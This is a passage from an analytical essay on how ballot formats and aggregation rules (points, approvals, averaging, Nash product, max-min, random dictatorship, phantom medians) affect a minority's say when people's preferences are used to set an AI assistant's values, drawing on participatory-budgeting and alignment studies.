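Approvals work well for deciding which principles to include in a document, since it can hold several. But if the document has room for two values, the seventy get both of theirs and the thirty get none. Under points, deference would come second and be included, but the thirty might still lose every contested case, because caution would still have the largest average weight.

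Points are also the easiest format to exaggerate in. The table shows the averages if one or both groups put all 100 points on their favourite value.

| Who exaggerates | Caution | Candour | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 43.5 | 25.5 | 31.0 |
| Only the thirty | 42.0 | 21.0 | **37.0** |
| Only the seventy | **71.5** | 4.5 | 24.0 |
| Everyone | 70.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

If everyone exaggerates, the points show only how many people like each option best, which a much simpler ballot could show. The thirty could not change the result of majority comparisons by lying, because the seventy outvote them on every pair.

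Some organisers limit exaggeration directly. Pournaras says Aarau required voters to give points to at least three projects for this reason, and reports that few voters chose the most lopsided split the rule allowed. This is mildly reassuring, but people have more reason to spread their points across 33 city projects than across three opposed values.

### Experiments with city budgets

The most direct comparisons of formats come from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money. Voters see a list of projects with descriptions and, usually, costs. Besides approvals, rankings and points, some cities use knapsack ballots, which let voters choose any set of projects that fits within the budget.

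Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, recruited just over 1,800 people on Mechanical Turk for four mock elections of 10 or 20 projects each. Each participant used one of six formats. Participants were fastest when approving up to a fixed number of projects and slowest when ranking projects by value for money. The next slowest formats were dividing 100 points and threshold approval, in which people approve every project worth at least a stated number of points to them.

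Threshold approval would remove the uncertainty about cut-offs in the example above. According to Fairstein and colleagues, work by Benadè and others found that it had the strongest theoretical guarantees and the best results in simulations. But it did not stand out when people used it. Voters have to divide up the points in their heads to decide whether a project is worth ten, so the ballot is harder to fill in than it looks.

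Participants rated ordinary approval as significantly easier than every other format except points. They also thought it captured their preferences significantly better than points did, even though a points ballot records everything an approval ballot does and more. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that people may have confused expressiveness with ease, or not considered the alternatives, since each person saw only one format. Rey and Maly note in their survey *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) that approval did best on every measure, but not by a large margin, and that only value-for-money rankings took much longer than the rest.

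### When the same people try several formats

Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, asked people to compare formats they had used. In March 2023, 180 students in Zurich voted on the same 24 projects in six formats: choosing any number of projects, choosing five, distributing five points, distributing ten points, ranking five projects, and distributing ten points among the five they had ranked. Their payment depended partly on whether their choices won.

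These students preferred the more expressive formats. Asked which they would recommend to a city, they put ranking five projects and distributing ten points among five projects at the top, with similar scores. Distributing ten points among all 24 projects came third, and choosing any number of projects came last, although they rated it easiest. In a statistical analysis, how well a format expressed people's preferences strongly predicted whether they recommended it, while ease made almost no difference.

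The tasks were different, which may explain why this seems to contradict the Mechanical Turk results. Fairstein and colleagues asked people to divide 100 points among up to 20 projects, while the students' favourite points format gave them ten points and a shortlist of five. Too few points can also be a problem, since 33 students complained that five points could not capture their preferences. The students may also have been unusually comfortable with complicated ballots, and they all used the formats in the same order, so practice could have helped them with the later ones.

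Their answers were fairly consistent from one format to another, but far from identical.

| Formats compared | What counts as consistent | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Choose any number; choose five | One list contains the other | 82% |
| Five points; ten points | No project loses points when there are more to give | 81% |
| Choose five; rank five | The same five projects | 41% |
| Rank five; distribute ten points among them | No project gets fewer points than one ranked below it | 66% |

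Most changes were small, and 77% of students changed at most one project between choosing five and ranking five. But within a single session, about a third gave points that contradicted their own ranking. Organisers should give little weight to a difference of one or two points on one person's ballot.

Other studies use less strict measures. *Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) reports that people's choices in Aarau were 97.1% consistent across formats on average. It compares ballots over pairs of projects, so someone who replaces one favourite can still agree with their earlier ballot on most pairs.

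Fairstein and colleagues tested memory instead, by asking people about the vote they had just cast. On average, 58 of the roughly 75 people in each group passed. People who had ranked projects did best, and those who had divided points did clearly worst, perhaps because they found points confusing or divided them without much thought.

### Real city ballots

Real votes avoid the problem of participants who have no stake in the result. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) contains data from 124 official ballots, mostly run by local governments and foundations in the United States. In some of them, people could vote on the same projects a second time in another format, for research. A person's second vote usually resembled their own first vote much more closely than other people's second votes did, so people had not just clicked at random.

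In 17 elections, the same people used both an approval ballot and a knapsack ballot. The projects they chose with the approval ballot were significantly more expensive on average in 13 of the elections and significantly cheaper in two. The choices were more expensive partly because approval ballots do not make people consider the budget. AI principles also involve tradeoffs, since a more cautious assistant, for example, may be less useful. If a ballot leaves out these tradeoffs, people may support principles they would not support if they saw them.

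Ballots with more projects or longer descriptions took more time, but people were no more likely to abandon them. Gelauff and Goel consider the effect of format on abandonment an open question. Elections with knapsack ballots had an abandonment rate about four percentage points higher than those with approval ballots, after allowing for differences in length and budget, but cities that choose an unusual format may also recruit different voters. In the few elections that randomly assigned a second format, fewer people abandoned knapsack ballots than rankings, even though knapsack ballots took longer.

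### How often the winners change

The choice of format matters most to an organiser if it changes the result. In the Zurich experiment, five of the six formats divided support among the projects similarly. The sixth, which let voters choose any number of projects, spread support more evenly and made the strongest projects harder to identify.

Yang and colleagues also counted how many projects won under one format but not another, averaged over budgets that could fund at most ten projects. Under the usual rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out, the average was 1.69. This is less than one swap, since replacing one winner with another counts as two changes. The average fell to 1.13 under the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. Changing the rule affected the winners more than changing the format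 did.

Fairstein and colleagues also found that the winners often depended on the format under the usual rule but hardly changed under equal shares. But the researchers left out people who had failed the memory test, so their comparison excludes many of those who struggled with a format.

Gelauff and Goel used rankings from 31 elections to isolate the effect of the counting rule. They calculated how each city would have spent its money under different rules and scored the similarity of the results, with 1 meaning identical budgets. Counting only first choices and counting everyone's top five gave budgets with a similarity of 0.76, while different versions of the Borda count scored at least 0.90 against each other. An organiser who uses approvals should therefore choose carefully how many each person may give, while the exact version of Borda matters less.

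### From city projects to AI behaviour

The findings on effort are the most likely to carry over to questions about AI. Dividing 100 points among 20 principles should be at least as tiring as dividing them among 20 playgrounds and bicycle racks, and probably more so, because principles are more abstract. The Zurich students preferred to work from a shortlist, and that finding should also be useful to anyone with a long list of principles.

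The findings on winners are less reassuring, because a city can build both a playground and a bicycle rack, but an assistant cannot both add warnings to a fasting plan and leave them out. People who dislike an assistant's default behaviour may also encounter it every day, whereas those who lose a city vote can ignore the playground.

Formats are also more likely to give similar results when people mostly like the same things, or when their differences don't split them into opposing groups. Neither is true of the 100 people in the example, and none of these experiments were designed to test a population like theirs. An organiser who expects an opposed minority should not assume that the formats will differ as little as they did in Zurich.

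### Rating scales and a trained model

City votes end with a list of projects, whereas a developer may use people's answers to train a model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how the treatment of those answers affects the result. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five replies to prompts related to gender. Each reply was rated on a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. In about 85% of cases, people who rated the same reply on the same quality did not all give the same rating.

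The team used the toxicity ratings to train seven small and medium-sized models, then had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of their replies. Its scores matched human experts' judgements 85% of the time. The table shows how far toxicity fell, on average, from its level before this training.

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | **0.242** |
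| Three-point scale, every rating kept | 0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | 0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority rating for each reply | 0.158 |
| Five-point scale, first person's rating only | 0.146 |
| Five-point scale, only replies that everyone rated the same | 0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than the two-point scale did. Keeping every rating reduced it about 53% more than using the majority's rating. Models trained on women's ratings scored only 0.035 lower than models trained on men's, so how the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect than the raters' gender.

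Everyone answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers merged or removed answers afterwards to compare three formats. People who see only "toxic" and "not toxic" might answer differently. The two-point version also contained fewer ratings, so its weaker effect could come partly from having less data.

The same problem affects the comparison of ways to handle disagreement. If people disagreed about 85% of the replies, keeping only the unanimous ones leaves roughly 260 of the original 1,761. But the amount of data cannot explain every difference, because averaging worked much better than using the first person's rating, and both leave one rating per reply.

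This is probably because an average still reflects a strong objection. Suppose two people rate a reply 2 for toxicity and a third rates it 5. The majority rating is 2, but the average is 3, so averaging keeps some of the third person's concern in the training data.

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer, but their results support only the narrower claim that discarding disagreement weakened training against toxicity. They did not measure whether the people who disagreed were happier with the resulting model. Someone who thought the original replies were harmless might like the model with the lowest toxicity score least. Averaging did well on this test, but that does not show it is fair to an opposed minority.

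### Matching the format to the question

An organiser can combine formats. For example, participants could choose the five principles that matter most to them from a list of 24 and divide ten points among those. They could then compare replies to a few requests where the leading principles conflict. The first two steps show what people care about and how much, and the last shows what they want the assistant to do.

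In the table below, the entries on burden are based mainly on the experiments above and the earlier studies of quadratic surveys. The entries on exaggeration are based mostly on theory, because few of these studies gave participants much reason to exaggerate.

| Format | What it reveals | Burden | Openness to exaggeration | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear points | How much each value matters compared with the others | Low for a shortlist, high for a long list | High: people can put everything on one value | How much weight should each of a few values have? |
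| Quadratic points | Strength of feeling, and opposition if votes against are possible | High: people need software to track the cost | Moderate: each extra vote costs more than the last | Which issues do people care about most? |
| Pairwise comparisons | Order, but not strength | Low per question, but a long list needs many questions | Low for strength, though people can misreport their order | Which of two principles or replies should win when they conflict? |
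| Ranking a shortlist | Order among a few favourites | Moderate | Moderate: people can leave out a strong rival | Which few principles should come first? |
| Approval ballot | What people find acceptable, with an unknown cut-off | Low | Moderate: people can approve only their favourite | Which principles belong in the document? |
| Agree, disagree or pass | Support, opposition and groups that vote alike | Low per statement | Moderate: people can vote against rivals they find acceptable | Where do groups agree, and where do they clash? |

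## What averaging does to an opposed minority

Many organisers, whatever format they use, finish by averaging everyone's weights for each value to get the mean profile. A developer can then score any reply by multiplying how well it does on each value by that value's average weight and adding the results, as a teacher combines homework and exam marks into one grade.

### The Moral Machine proposal

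An influential version of this idea comes from research on self-driving cars. The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups the car should sacrifice. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could make such choices automatically.

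The researchers described each option with 23 numbers, including how many women, elderly people and dogs would be sacrificed and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. For each person, they estimated a weight for each number. An option's score for that person is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and the researchers picked the weights that made the person's actual choices most likely. They then averaged the weights across all 1.3 million people. In an emergency, the car would score its options with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

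The method is simple and fast, which matters when a car has a split second to act and cannot consult 1.3 million separate models. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that averaging people's weights gives scores as close to the mean of everyone's own scores as any single set of weights can. They also prove that once one set of weights represents everyone, the option with the highest score is a winner under all the common voting rules, including Borda and Copeland. Organisers who average first do not need to choose between those rules, but this is because averaging has already settled the disagreements that the rules handle differently. The combined model treats people as sharing one set of weights and departing from it only by chance.

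Another argument for averaging is that it gives everyone equal influence, but this holds only if everyone's weights have the same length, as defined earlier for point budgets. Noothigattu and colleagues do not describe scaling the weights to equal length. In their model, longer weights mean more predictable choices, so someone who answers consistently moves the average further than someone who wavers. Each person made only about 14 comparisons, so some of that apparent consistency could easily be luck.

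To test the averaging step, the researchers drew 3,000 dilemmas and compared the system's choice with the Borda winner among the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. With two options, the Borda count is in effect a majority vote, so the 98.2% match is evidence that averaging follows the majority. The test provides little evidence about minorities, because a system that ignored them altogether would have scored even higher.

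Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed answers to cancel out in the average. This is reasonable if people's mistakes point in different directions. But averaging also cancels sincere disagreement, because an answer has the same effect on the average whether the person misread the question or holds the opposite view.

### How often the minority wins

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) use a deliberately simple model of this problem to ask what share of contested cases the minority wins. The population consists of a majority and a minority, and everyone within each group has the same weights.

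They find that averaging gives the minority less than a proportional share even when everyone answers honestly, and that the shortfall grows as the groups' priorities diverge. To see why, we can again picture each person's weights as an arrow. The difference between two replies is also an arrow, showing how much more caution, candour or deference the first reply offers than the second. A person prefers the first reply if this arrow is less than 90 degrees from their own.

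Suppose the two groups' arrows are t degrees apart. The groups disagree on a case only if its arrow falls in one of two wedges, on opposite sides of the circle, each t degrees wide. If cases point in every direction equally often, this happens in 2t/360, or t/180, of cases. Groups whose arrows are 90 degrees apart therefore disagree on half of all cases.

The average arrow lies somewhere between the two groups' arrows. If it is p degrees from the majority's, it gives a different answer from the majority's in p/180 of cases, and in all of those it gives the minority's answer. Dividing one fraction by the other gives the result:

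Minority's share of contested cases = p / t

This ratio appears in the appendix to the extended version of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. To find p, let a be the minority's share of the population and give every arrow a length of 1. The majority contributes 1 − a in its own direction. The minority contributes a cos t in that direction and a sin t at right angles to it. The average therefore lies at an angle given by:

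tan p = a sin t / (1 − a + a cos t)

A proportional result would require p to equal a times t. The formula comes very close to this when t is small, but as t grows, more of the minority's arrow points against the majority's, and that part shortens the average without turning it. If the groups are exactly opposed, the thirty people cancel thirty of the seventy, and the remaining forty alone determine the direction.

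The table applies the formula to a minority of 30%.

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases that are contested | Contested cases the minority wins | Share of all cases decided against the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | **30%** | 12% |
| 90° | 50% | **26%** | 37% |
| 150° | 83% | **13%** | 73% |
| 170° | 94% | **4%** | 90% |

As the groups move apart, the minority has more disputes with the majority and wins a smaller fraction of them. The same happens with minorities of other sizes. By the same formula, a minority of 40% wins 37% of contested cases when the groups are 90 degrees apart and 26% when they are 150 degrees apart, while a minority of 10% wins 7% and 2% respectively.

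A high overall rate of agreement can hide the effect of averaging on an opposed minority, as it might in OpenAI's survey. In this model, the average gives the majority's answer in 95% of all cases when the groups are 30 degrees apart and in 96% when they are 170 degrees apart, but at 170 degrees it almost always goes against three people in ten.

Averaging still gives the minority more influence than some alternatives would. If all 100 people voted on each case separately, the thirty would lose every case on which the two groups disagreed. Feffer and colleagues point out that taking the median of each weight would also let the majority win every time.

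### What the result depends on

The formula assumes that every arrow has the same length. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Feffer (2023) explains that equal lengths prevent any one person from having undue influence. The minority wins more often than the table shows if its arrows are longer than the majority's, and less often if they are shorter.

The example also assumes that everyone within a group holds the same view. Feffer and colleagues say that the problem remains when people within a group differ, and the arrows show why. Suppose half of the thirty lean 40 degrees to one side of their group's overall direction and half lean 40 degrees to the other. Their differences partly cancel, so their combined arrow is 77% as long as it would be if they agreed. If the majority is united and its arrow is at 90 degrees to theirs, the share of contested cases decided in line with the minority's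 overall direction falls from 26% to 20%. If the majority were equally divided, its arrow would shorten by the same proportion and the share would return to 26%.

For an AI assistant, the hardest assumption to defend is that cases point in every direction equally often, because users make some kinds of request far more often than others. Suppose leaving the warnings out of the fasting plan loses one unit of caution and gains one unit of deference. In the mean profile of the 100 people, caution has 43.5 points and deference has 31, so the assistant includes the warnings. If every contested case were like this one, the thirty would win none of them.

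The thirty would win a case only if the gain in deference were more than about 1.4 times the loss of caution. If it were more than six times the loss, the seventy would also want the warnings left out, and there would be no dispute. The thirty could therefore win all of the contested cases or none of them, depending on which requests users make. To predict how a minority would fare, an organiser needs a sample of real requests as well as the weights.

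Two groups can be more than 90 degrees apart only if at least one value has a positive weight for one group and a negative weight for the other. Ordinary points cannot be negative, so the worst results in the table might seem impossible with a point budget. On their original points, the seventy and the thirty are about 74 degrees apart.

But many hard cases are trade-offs, in which a reply that does better on one value does worse on another. Suppose the gains and losses in each case add up to zero. Adding ten points to all three of someone's weights would then never change their choice, so their choices depend only on how far each weight is above or below their average of 33.3. These differences are (26.7, −3.3, −23.3) for the seventy and (−28.3, −18.3, 46.7) for the thirty, and the angle between them is about 150 degrees.

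The next table gives the share of contested cases that the thirty win, calculated from the invented profiles. "Equal lengths" means the organisers scale everyone's arrow to the same length before averaging. In the second row, they do this after subtracting each person's average.

| Kind of case | Angle between the groups | Equal lengths | Points as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination of gains and losses | 73.7° | 27% | **32%** |
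| Gains and losses add up to zero | 150.5° | **12%** | 27% |

When points are used as given, the thirty do roughly as well as their numbers warrant, and slightly better in the first row. Their stronger feelings give them longer arrows than the seventy have, which makes up for much of what they lose by being opposed. Scaling all arrows to the same length removes the minority's main protection in this population, even though it sounds fairer.

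### When groups answer strategically

So far, everyone has reported their true weights. Feffer and colleagues also treat the exercise as a game in which each group can report any arrow of length 1 and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true priorities. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own.

The paper first proves that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point in the majority's true direction. It does this by shifting its report away from the minority's just far enough to cancel the minority's effect on that direction. In any equilibrium, the majority therefore wins every contested case, because otherwise it would change its report.

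The minority has much less power. Once the majority has reported, a minority of share a can turn the average by at most the angle whose sine is a / (1 − a), which is about 25 degrees for a minority of 30%. Its best tactic is to report an arrow at right angles to the resulting average. Pointing directly opposite the majority only shortens the average without turning it.

An equilibrium exists when the angle between the groups' true priorities is less than 180 degrees minus this maximum turn. For a minority of 30%, the limit is about 155 degrees. At 150 degrees there is an equilibrium, in which the minority's share of contested cases is zero, down from 13% with honest answers. At 170 degrees there is none, because the minority can gain by pulling the average to either side, and whatever the majority reports, at least one group would want to change its answer. For a minority of 40%, the limit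 falls to about 138 degrees, so instability is most likely when the groups are similar in size and strongly opposed.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group would not need to coordinate, as long as each person knew the group sizes and the direction of the average. Participants in a one-off survey normally know neither, and one person among a thousand has little to gain from working out the best lie. The finding is more worrying when organisers repeat an exercise and publish its results, or when a campaign tells its supporters how to answer.

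### Exaggeration with a point budget

A point budget limits what people can report, so strategy works differently. Suppose the seventy move all ten points from their least favourite value to candour. The table shows the resulting averages and two further moves the groups could make.

| Report from each of the seventy | Report from each of the thirty | Caution | Candour | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
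| (60, 30, 10), honest | (5, 15, 80), honest | 43.5 | 25.5 | **31.0** |
| (60, 40, 0) | (5, 15, 80), honest | 43.5 | **32.5** | 24.0 |
| (60, 40, 0) | (0, 0, 100) | 42.0 | 28.0 | **30.0** |
| (55, 45, 0) | (0, 0, 100) | 38.5 | **31.5** | 30.0 |

The first move is enough to put candour ahead of deference, which turns an order that nobody held into the majority's own. The seventy could get the same result by moving only about four points each. Because they leave their score for caution unchanged, an organiser looking for people who put all their points on one favourite would not notice anything unusual.

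The thirty can restore deference to second place by putting all 100 points on it. The seventy can then reverse the order again by moving another five points to candour. After that, the thirty cannot exaggerate any further, but the seventy can still adjust their points.

Even so, the seventy cannot get everything that Feffer and colleagues' theorem would allow. To make the average match their true profile while the thirty answer honestly, each of the seventy would have to report about (84, 36, −20), and an ordinary budget doesn't allow negative points. The thirty's honest answers alone keep the average for deference at 24 or higher. Letting people vote against a value would remove this floor. Organisers have good reasons to record opposition, but if they also average the answers, they give a strategic majority another way to overrule a minority.

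### How ratings cancel out

Cancellation also happens when people rate a single behaviour and nobody exaggerates. Suppose 100 people rate an assistant's adding moral advice to its answers, on a scale from −10 to 10. Sixty people give it 6 and forty give it −9. The positive ratings total 360 and the negative ratings −360, so the average is zero.

OpenAI's CoVal project, published in January 2026, combines ratings on the same scale. In the full version of the dataset, Hitzig and colleagues calculate how much each criterion adds to the score of a reply that meets it:

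Contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A reply's score is the sum of the contributions of all the criteria it meets, divided by the highest score any reply could achieve for that prompt. The fourth root of the number of raters gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but sixteen times as many raters only double the weight. The table applies the rule to invented ratings from 100 people, so the fourth root is about 3.2.

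| Ratings | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people give +1 | 1.0 | **3.2** |
| 60 give +6 and 40 give −8 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 60 give +6 and 40 give −9 | 0.0 | **0.0** |
| 90 give +1 and 10 give −10 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

A criterion that everyone faintly likes counts for more than twice as much as one that divides people sharply. When the average is exactly zero, including moral advice doesn't change a reply's score, even though all 100 people care about it. And when the two sides are this close, the criterion would start to count against a reply if a single opponent changed their rating from −9 to −10.

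The core version goes further by leaving out contested criteria. Hitzig and colleagues use language models and human reviewers to rewrite every criterion so that its weight is positive and to merge criteria that repeat one another. They then choose a few to keep, which is four for about 95% of prompts. A criterion whose ratings cancel out is unlikely to be kept, which helps explain why the core version often reflects dominant views.

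In one published example, a question about a universal basic income, the full version includes a criterion about presenting arguments on both sides and another about taking a clear, one-sided stance. The core version keeps only the first. A developer who read only the core criteria would not know that participants had considered whether the assistant should take a side. The example does not include individual ratings, so readers cannot tell how many people wanted a clear stance.

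Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 prompts with 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. The scores matched individual choices a little over 60% of the time. The team also averaged the participants' rankings for each prompt and compared the scores with this combined ranking, where agreement was 75% for the full version and 76% for the core version.

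The scores therefore predicted the crowd's average much better than they predicted any one person's choice. Some of the gap is probably noise in individual answers, but some could be lasting disagreement, and the published averages do not separate the two. The test was also unlikely to reveal a neglected minority, because for each prompt participants ranked only the reply that had done best with the original crowd and two rewritten versions of it. People who disliked that reply had only variations on it to choose from.

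The same feature of the test may explain why the two versions performed so similarly. They ordered pairs of replies the same way about 90% of the time, which Hitzig and colleagues take as a sign that the core version preserves most of the information in the full one. This may be true for replies already close to the majority's taste, but it is a riskier assumption for replies that differ on the criteria the core version leaves out.

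Cancellation does less damage in CoVal than it would in training, because Hitzig and colleagues use the scores mainly for diagnosis. They say that any single score for a divided prompt encodes a particular compromise, and they recommend reporting results for subgroups or under other weightings. They also released the individual ratings, so other researchers can look for groups whose views don't show up in the averages. A developer who trained a model on the combined score alone would lose that information.

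### The influence of an intense few

Some people have the opposite worry, that averaging gives too much influence to a few people with extreme views. In the last row of the table above, ninety people mildly like a behaviour and ten hate it, and the average comes out against it. Hitzig and colleagues briefly note that aggregation methods differ in how sensitive they are to the strong preferences of a few participants.

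Their own rule is quite sensitive to them because of how it treats criteria that participants wrote themselves. Each of these has one rater, the person who wrote it, so a rating of 10 contributes 10. A ready-made criterion that sixteen people rated at 5 on average also contributes 10, because 5 is multiplied by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. One enthusiastic person can therefore affect the full score as much as sixteen people whose support is moderate on average.

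A reasonable argument for letting strong feelings count is that, if ratings accurately measure how much a behaviour matters to people, choosing the option with the highest average produces the greatest total satisfaction. Ten people who find moral advice humiliating may reasonably outweigh ninety who find it slightly useful. But people can give a rating of −10 as easily as −1, and they use scales differently, so organisers cannot be sure that the ten care as much as their ratings suggest. A point budget would reduce this problem but not remove it.

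The two worries are compatible because the average depends on the combined strength of each group's feelings and is not designed to give any group a particular share of decisions. The next table applies the same formula to the earlier case of a 30% minority whose priorities are 150 degrees from the majority's, but varies the length of the minority's arrows relative to the majority's.

| Strength of the minority's feelings compared with the majority's | Contested cases the minority wins |
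|---|---|
| Half as strong | 5% |
| Equally strong | **13%** |
| 1.7 times as strong | **30%** |
| 2.3 times as strong | 50% |
| 3 times as strong | 67% |

At this angle, the thirty win a proportional share of the disputes only if they feel about 1.7 times as strongly as the seventy. If they feel equally strongly, they win less than half of that share, and if they feel three times as strongly, they win two-thirds of the disputes. The change becomes more abrupt as the groups get closer to being exact opposites, at which point the group with the greater combined strength of feeling wins every dispute. Small errors in measuring intensity therefore matter most in the most divided populations.

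## Rules that give a minority more say

In the previous section, the assistant scored each reply with the average weights, so a modest lead for caution could decide every contested case of the same kind. Organisers can instead choose how much of the assistant's behaviour should follow each value. Under a policy of 70% caution and 30% deference, it might favour caution in seven cases out of ten and deference in the other three.

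### Totals, products and the worse-off group

To compare policies, we calculate each person's benefit by multiplying each value's share of the policy by the weight the person gives that value, then adding the results. A policy of pure caution gives each of the seventy a benefit of 60 and each of the thirty a benefit of 5.

The simplest rule picks the policy with the highest total benefit. The Nash product multiplies everyone's benefits instead of adding them. A max-min rule makes the benefit of the worse-off group as large as possible. The table shows the results for the 100 invented people, including what would happen if organisers used the mean profile as a policy.

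| Rule | Caution | Candour | Deference | Benefit to each of the seventy | Benefit to each of the thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 0% | 0% | **60.0** | 5.0 |
| Nash product | 69% | 0% | 31% | 44.3 | 28.5 |
| Max-min | 56% | 0% | 44% | 38.0 | **38.0** |
| Mean profile | 43.5% | 25.5% | 31% | 36.9 | 30.8 |

The first three rules leave out candour because both groups can do at least as well without it. Pure candour would give 30 to each of the seventy and 15 to each of the thirty. A policy of 40% caution and 60% deference would also give 30 to each of the seventy, but 50 to each of the thirty. That leaves only the share of caution, c, to choose. Each of the seventy gets 10 + 50c and each of the thirty gets 80 − 75c. The max-min policy sets c at 0.56, where the two amounts are equal, and the Nash product is highest when c is about 0.69.

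Multiplying people's benefits helps those who are badly off because the product depends on proportional gains. Raising one person's benefit from 5 to 10 doubles the product, and so does raising another's from 30 to 60.

The max-min policy is better for both groups than the mean profile, scoring 38 for each group, against 36.9 and 30.8. But this result depends on the measure of benefit, which assumes that twice as much of a value is twice as good. On that measure, the seventy would prefer pure caution, which scores 60 for them, to a policy matching their own weights, which scores 46. That assumption is reasonable if a share means a proportion of separate cases, since each extra case decided their way is worth about as much as the last. It is less reasonable if the assistant blends the values in every reply, because someone who gave candour 30 points probably wants some in each reply.

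If people instead want a policy close to their own weights, the distance can be measured by adding up the gaps for the three values. By this measure, the max-min policy is 68 points from the profile of the seventy and 102 from that of the thirty. The mean profile is closer to both, at 42 and 98 points, so both groups would prefer it. Organisers need to know what people want from a mix before they can say which mix is best.

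### Small groups and false reports

The max-min result doesn't depend on a group's size. If one person held the thirty's weights and the other 99 held the majority's, the policy would still have 44% deference. Under the Nash product size does matter, and a minority of ten would get a policy with 6% deference, while a minority of five would get one with none.

Adding up benefits has its own problem, because a minority with intense preferences can outweigh the majority. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) call this fanaticism in *Intuitions of Compromise*. In the example, the option with the highest total changes from pure caution to pure deference once the minority reaches 41 people, although the other 59 would still rank deference last.

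People can also influence the results under these rules by misreporting their weights. Under the Nash product, the thirty could raise deference's share from 31% to 36% by giving it all 100 points. Under max-min, the same exaggeration would cut deference's share from 44% to 40%, because the thirty would appear easier to satisfy. Reporting (0, 25, 75) would instead make them appear harder to satisfy and raise deference's share to 48%.

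The Nash product can treat all 100 people separately, so nobody has to define the groups. With a max-min rule for groups, the result can depend on how they are defined. If organisers divided people by age, and every age group had the same mix of cautious and deferential members, all the groups would have the same average benefit and the rule would choose pure caution. Applying max-min to individuals avoids this, but gives great influence to whoever is hardest to please.

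Bachmann and colleagues argue that people should decide democratically how much weight each stakeholder group gets, for example through a deliberative council advised by experts. This would be more legitimate than letting the developer decide, but a majority could still choose categories that hide the minority.

### Floors and lotteries

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a less drastic way of protecting people who are badly off. Organisers limit how much harm any person or group may suffer, then choose the policy with the highest total benefit within those limits. In the example, guaranteeing each of the thirty at least 20 would give 80% caution and 20% deference, leaving each of the seventy with 50. Extending the guarantee to all 100 people and raising it as far as possible, to 38, gives the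 max-min policy. Organisers can see how much the majority loses with each increase, but they have to justify the level they choose.

Another option is a random dictatorship, in which the organisers draw one person at random and the assistant follows that person's preferences. If they draw again for every contested case, the thirty win about 30% of the time, regardless of how strongly they feel or how much they disagree with the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain by lying under this rule, because a false report matters only if the liar is drawn, and then the assistant follows preferences the liar doesn't hold.

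They also prove that developers would not need to hold a draw each time. A single model with suitable settings, which varies its replies by chance, can have the same average effects, or come as close to them as the developer likes. Like the table above, this result assumes that benefits add up linearly, though Wojtowicz and colleagues allow researchers to add to the list of features they measure.

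Randomising the replies is hard to defend to users. Two people who ask for the same fasting plan could get different warnings purely by chance, and someone who dislikes the answer could keep asking until it changes. Offering several defaults would let users choose openly, at least where their choice affects nobody else.

A random dictatorship also gives every preference a chance, including dangerous ones. If one person in a thousand wants the assistant to help with poisoning somebody, the assistant would help in one case in a thousand. Developers would therefore have to exclude some replies beforehand, as OpenAI does with the hard rules in its Model Spec. Every rule that promises a minority a fixed share needs such exclusions, which leave the developer to decide which demands are too harmful to count.

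### Medians that resist exaggeration

Organisers who want honest answers without a lottery can use medians. The median is the middle value after sorting, so someone who already wants more caution than the median cannot raise it by asking for even more. In the example, however, seventy of the hundred answers for each value are the same, so the medians are 60 for caution, 30 for candour and 10 for deference. This is exactly the majority's profile, and the other thirty people have no influence on the result.

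In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues looked for a rule that resists exaggeration and still divides a budget fairly. They studied public money, but the mathematics applies to any division that adds up to 100%. In one of their examples, 100 people want the whole budget to go to one option and 99 want it all to go to another. The division with the smallest total distance from everyone's answers gives everything to the first option, even though the two sides are almost equal.

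One solution is to add fixed, imaginary votes called phantoms. Suppose voters are deciding how to split 100% between caution and one other option, and 70 people want 100% caution while 30 want none. The organisers add 101 phantom votes, at 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. The median of all 201 votes is 70%, which matches the share of people who want caution. Real voters still cannot gain by exaggerating, because the phantoms stay the same however people vote.

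With three or more values, the separate medians may not add up to 100%. Freeman and colleagues fix this by moving all the phantoms upwards together until the medians do. One version, called independent markets, is easier to understand as a game in which each person receives one credit per value and can spend all, some or none of it on that value. Each value's share of the policy is proportional to the credits spent on it, and people try to bring the result as close as possible to their own weights.

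In the example, the seventy spend all 70 of their caution credits, and the thirty spend all 30 of their deference credits. The seventy also spend about 43 credits on candour, just enough to bring it to the 30% they want. The result is 49% caution, 30% candour and 21% deference.

| Rule | Caution | Candour | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
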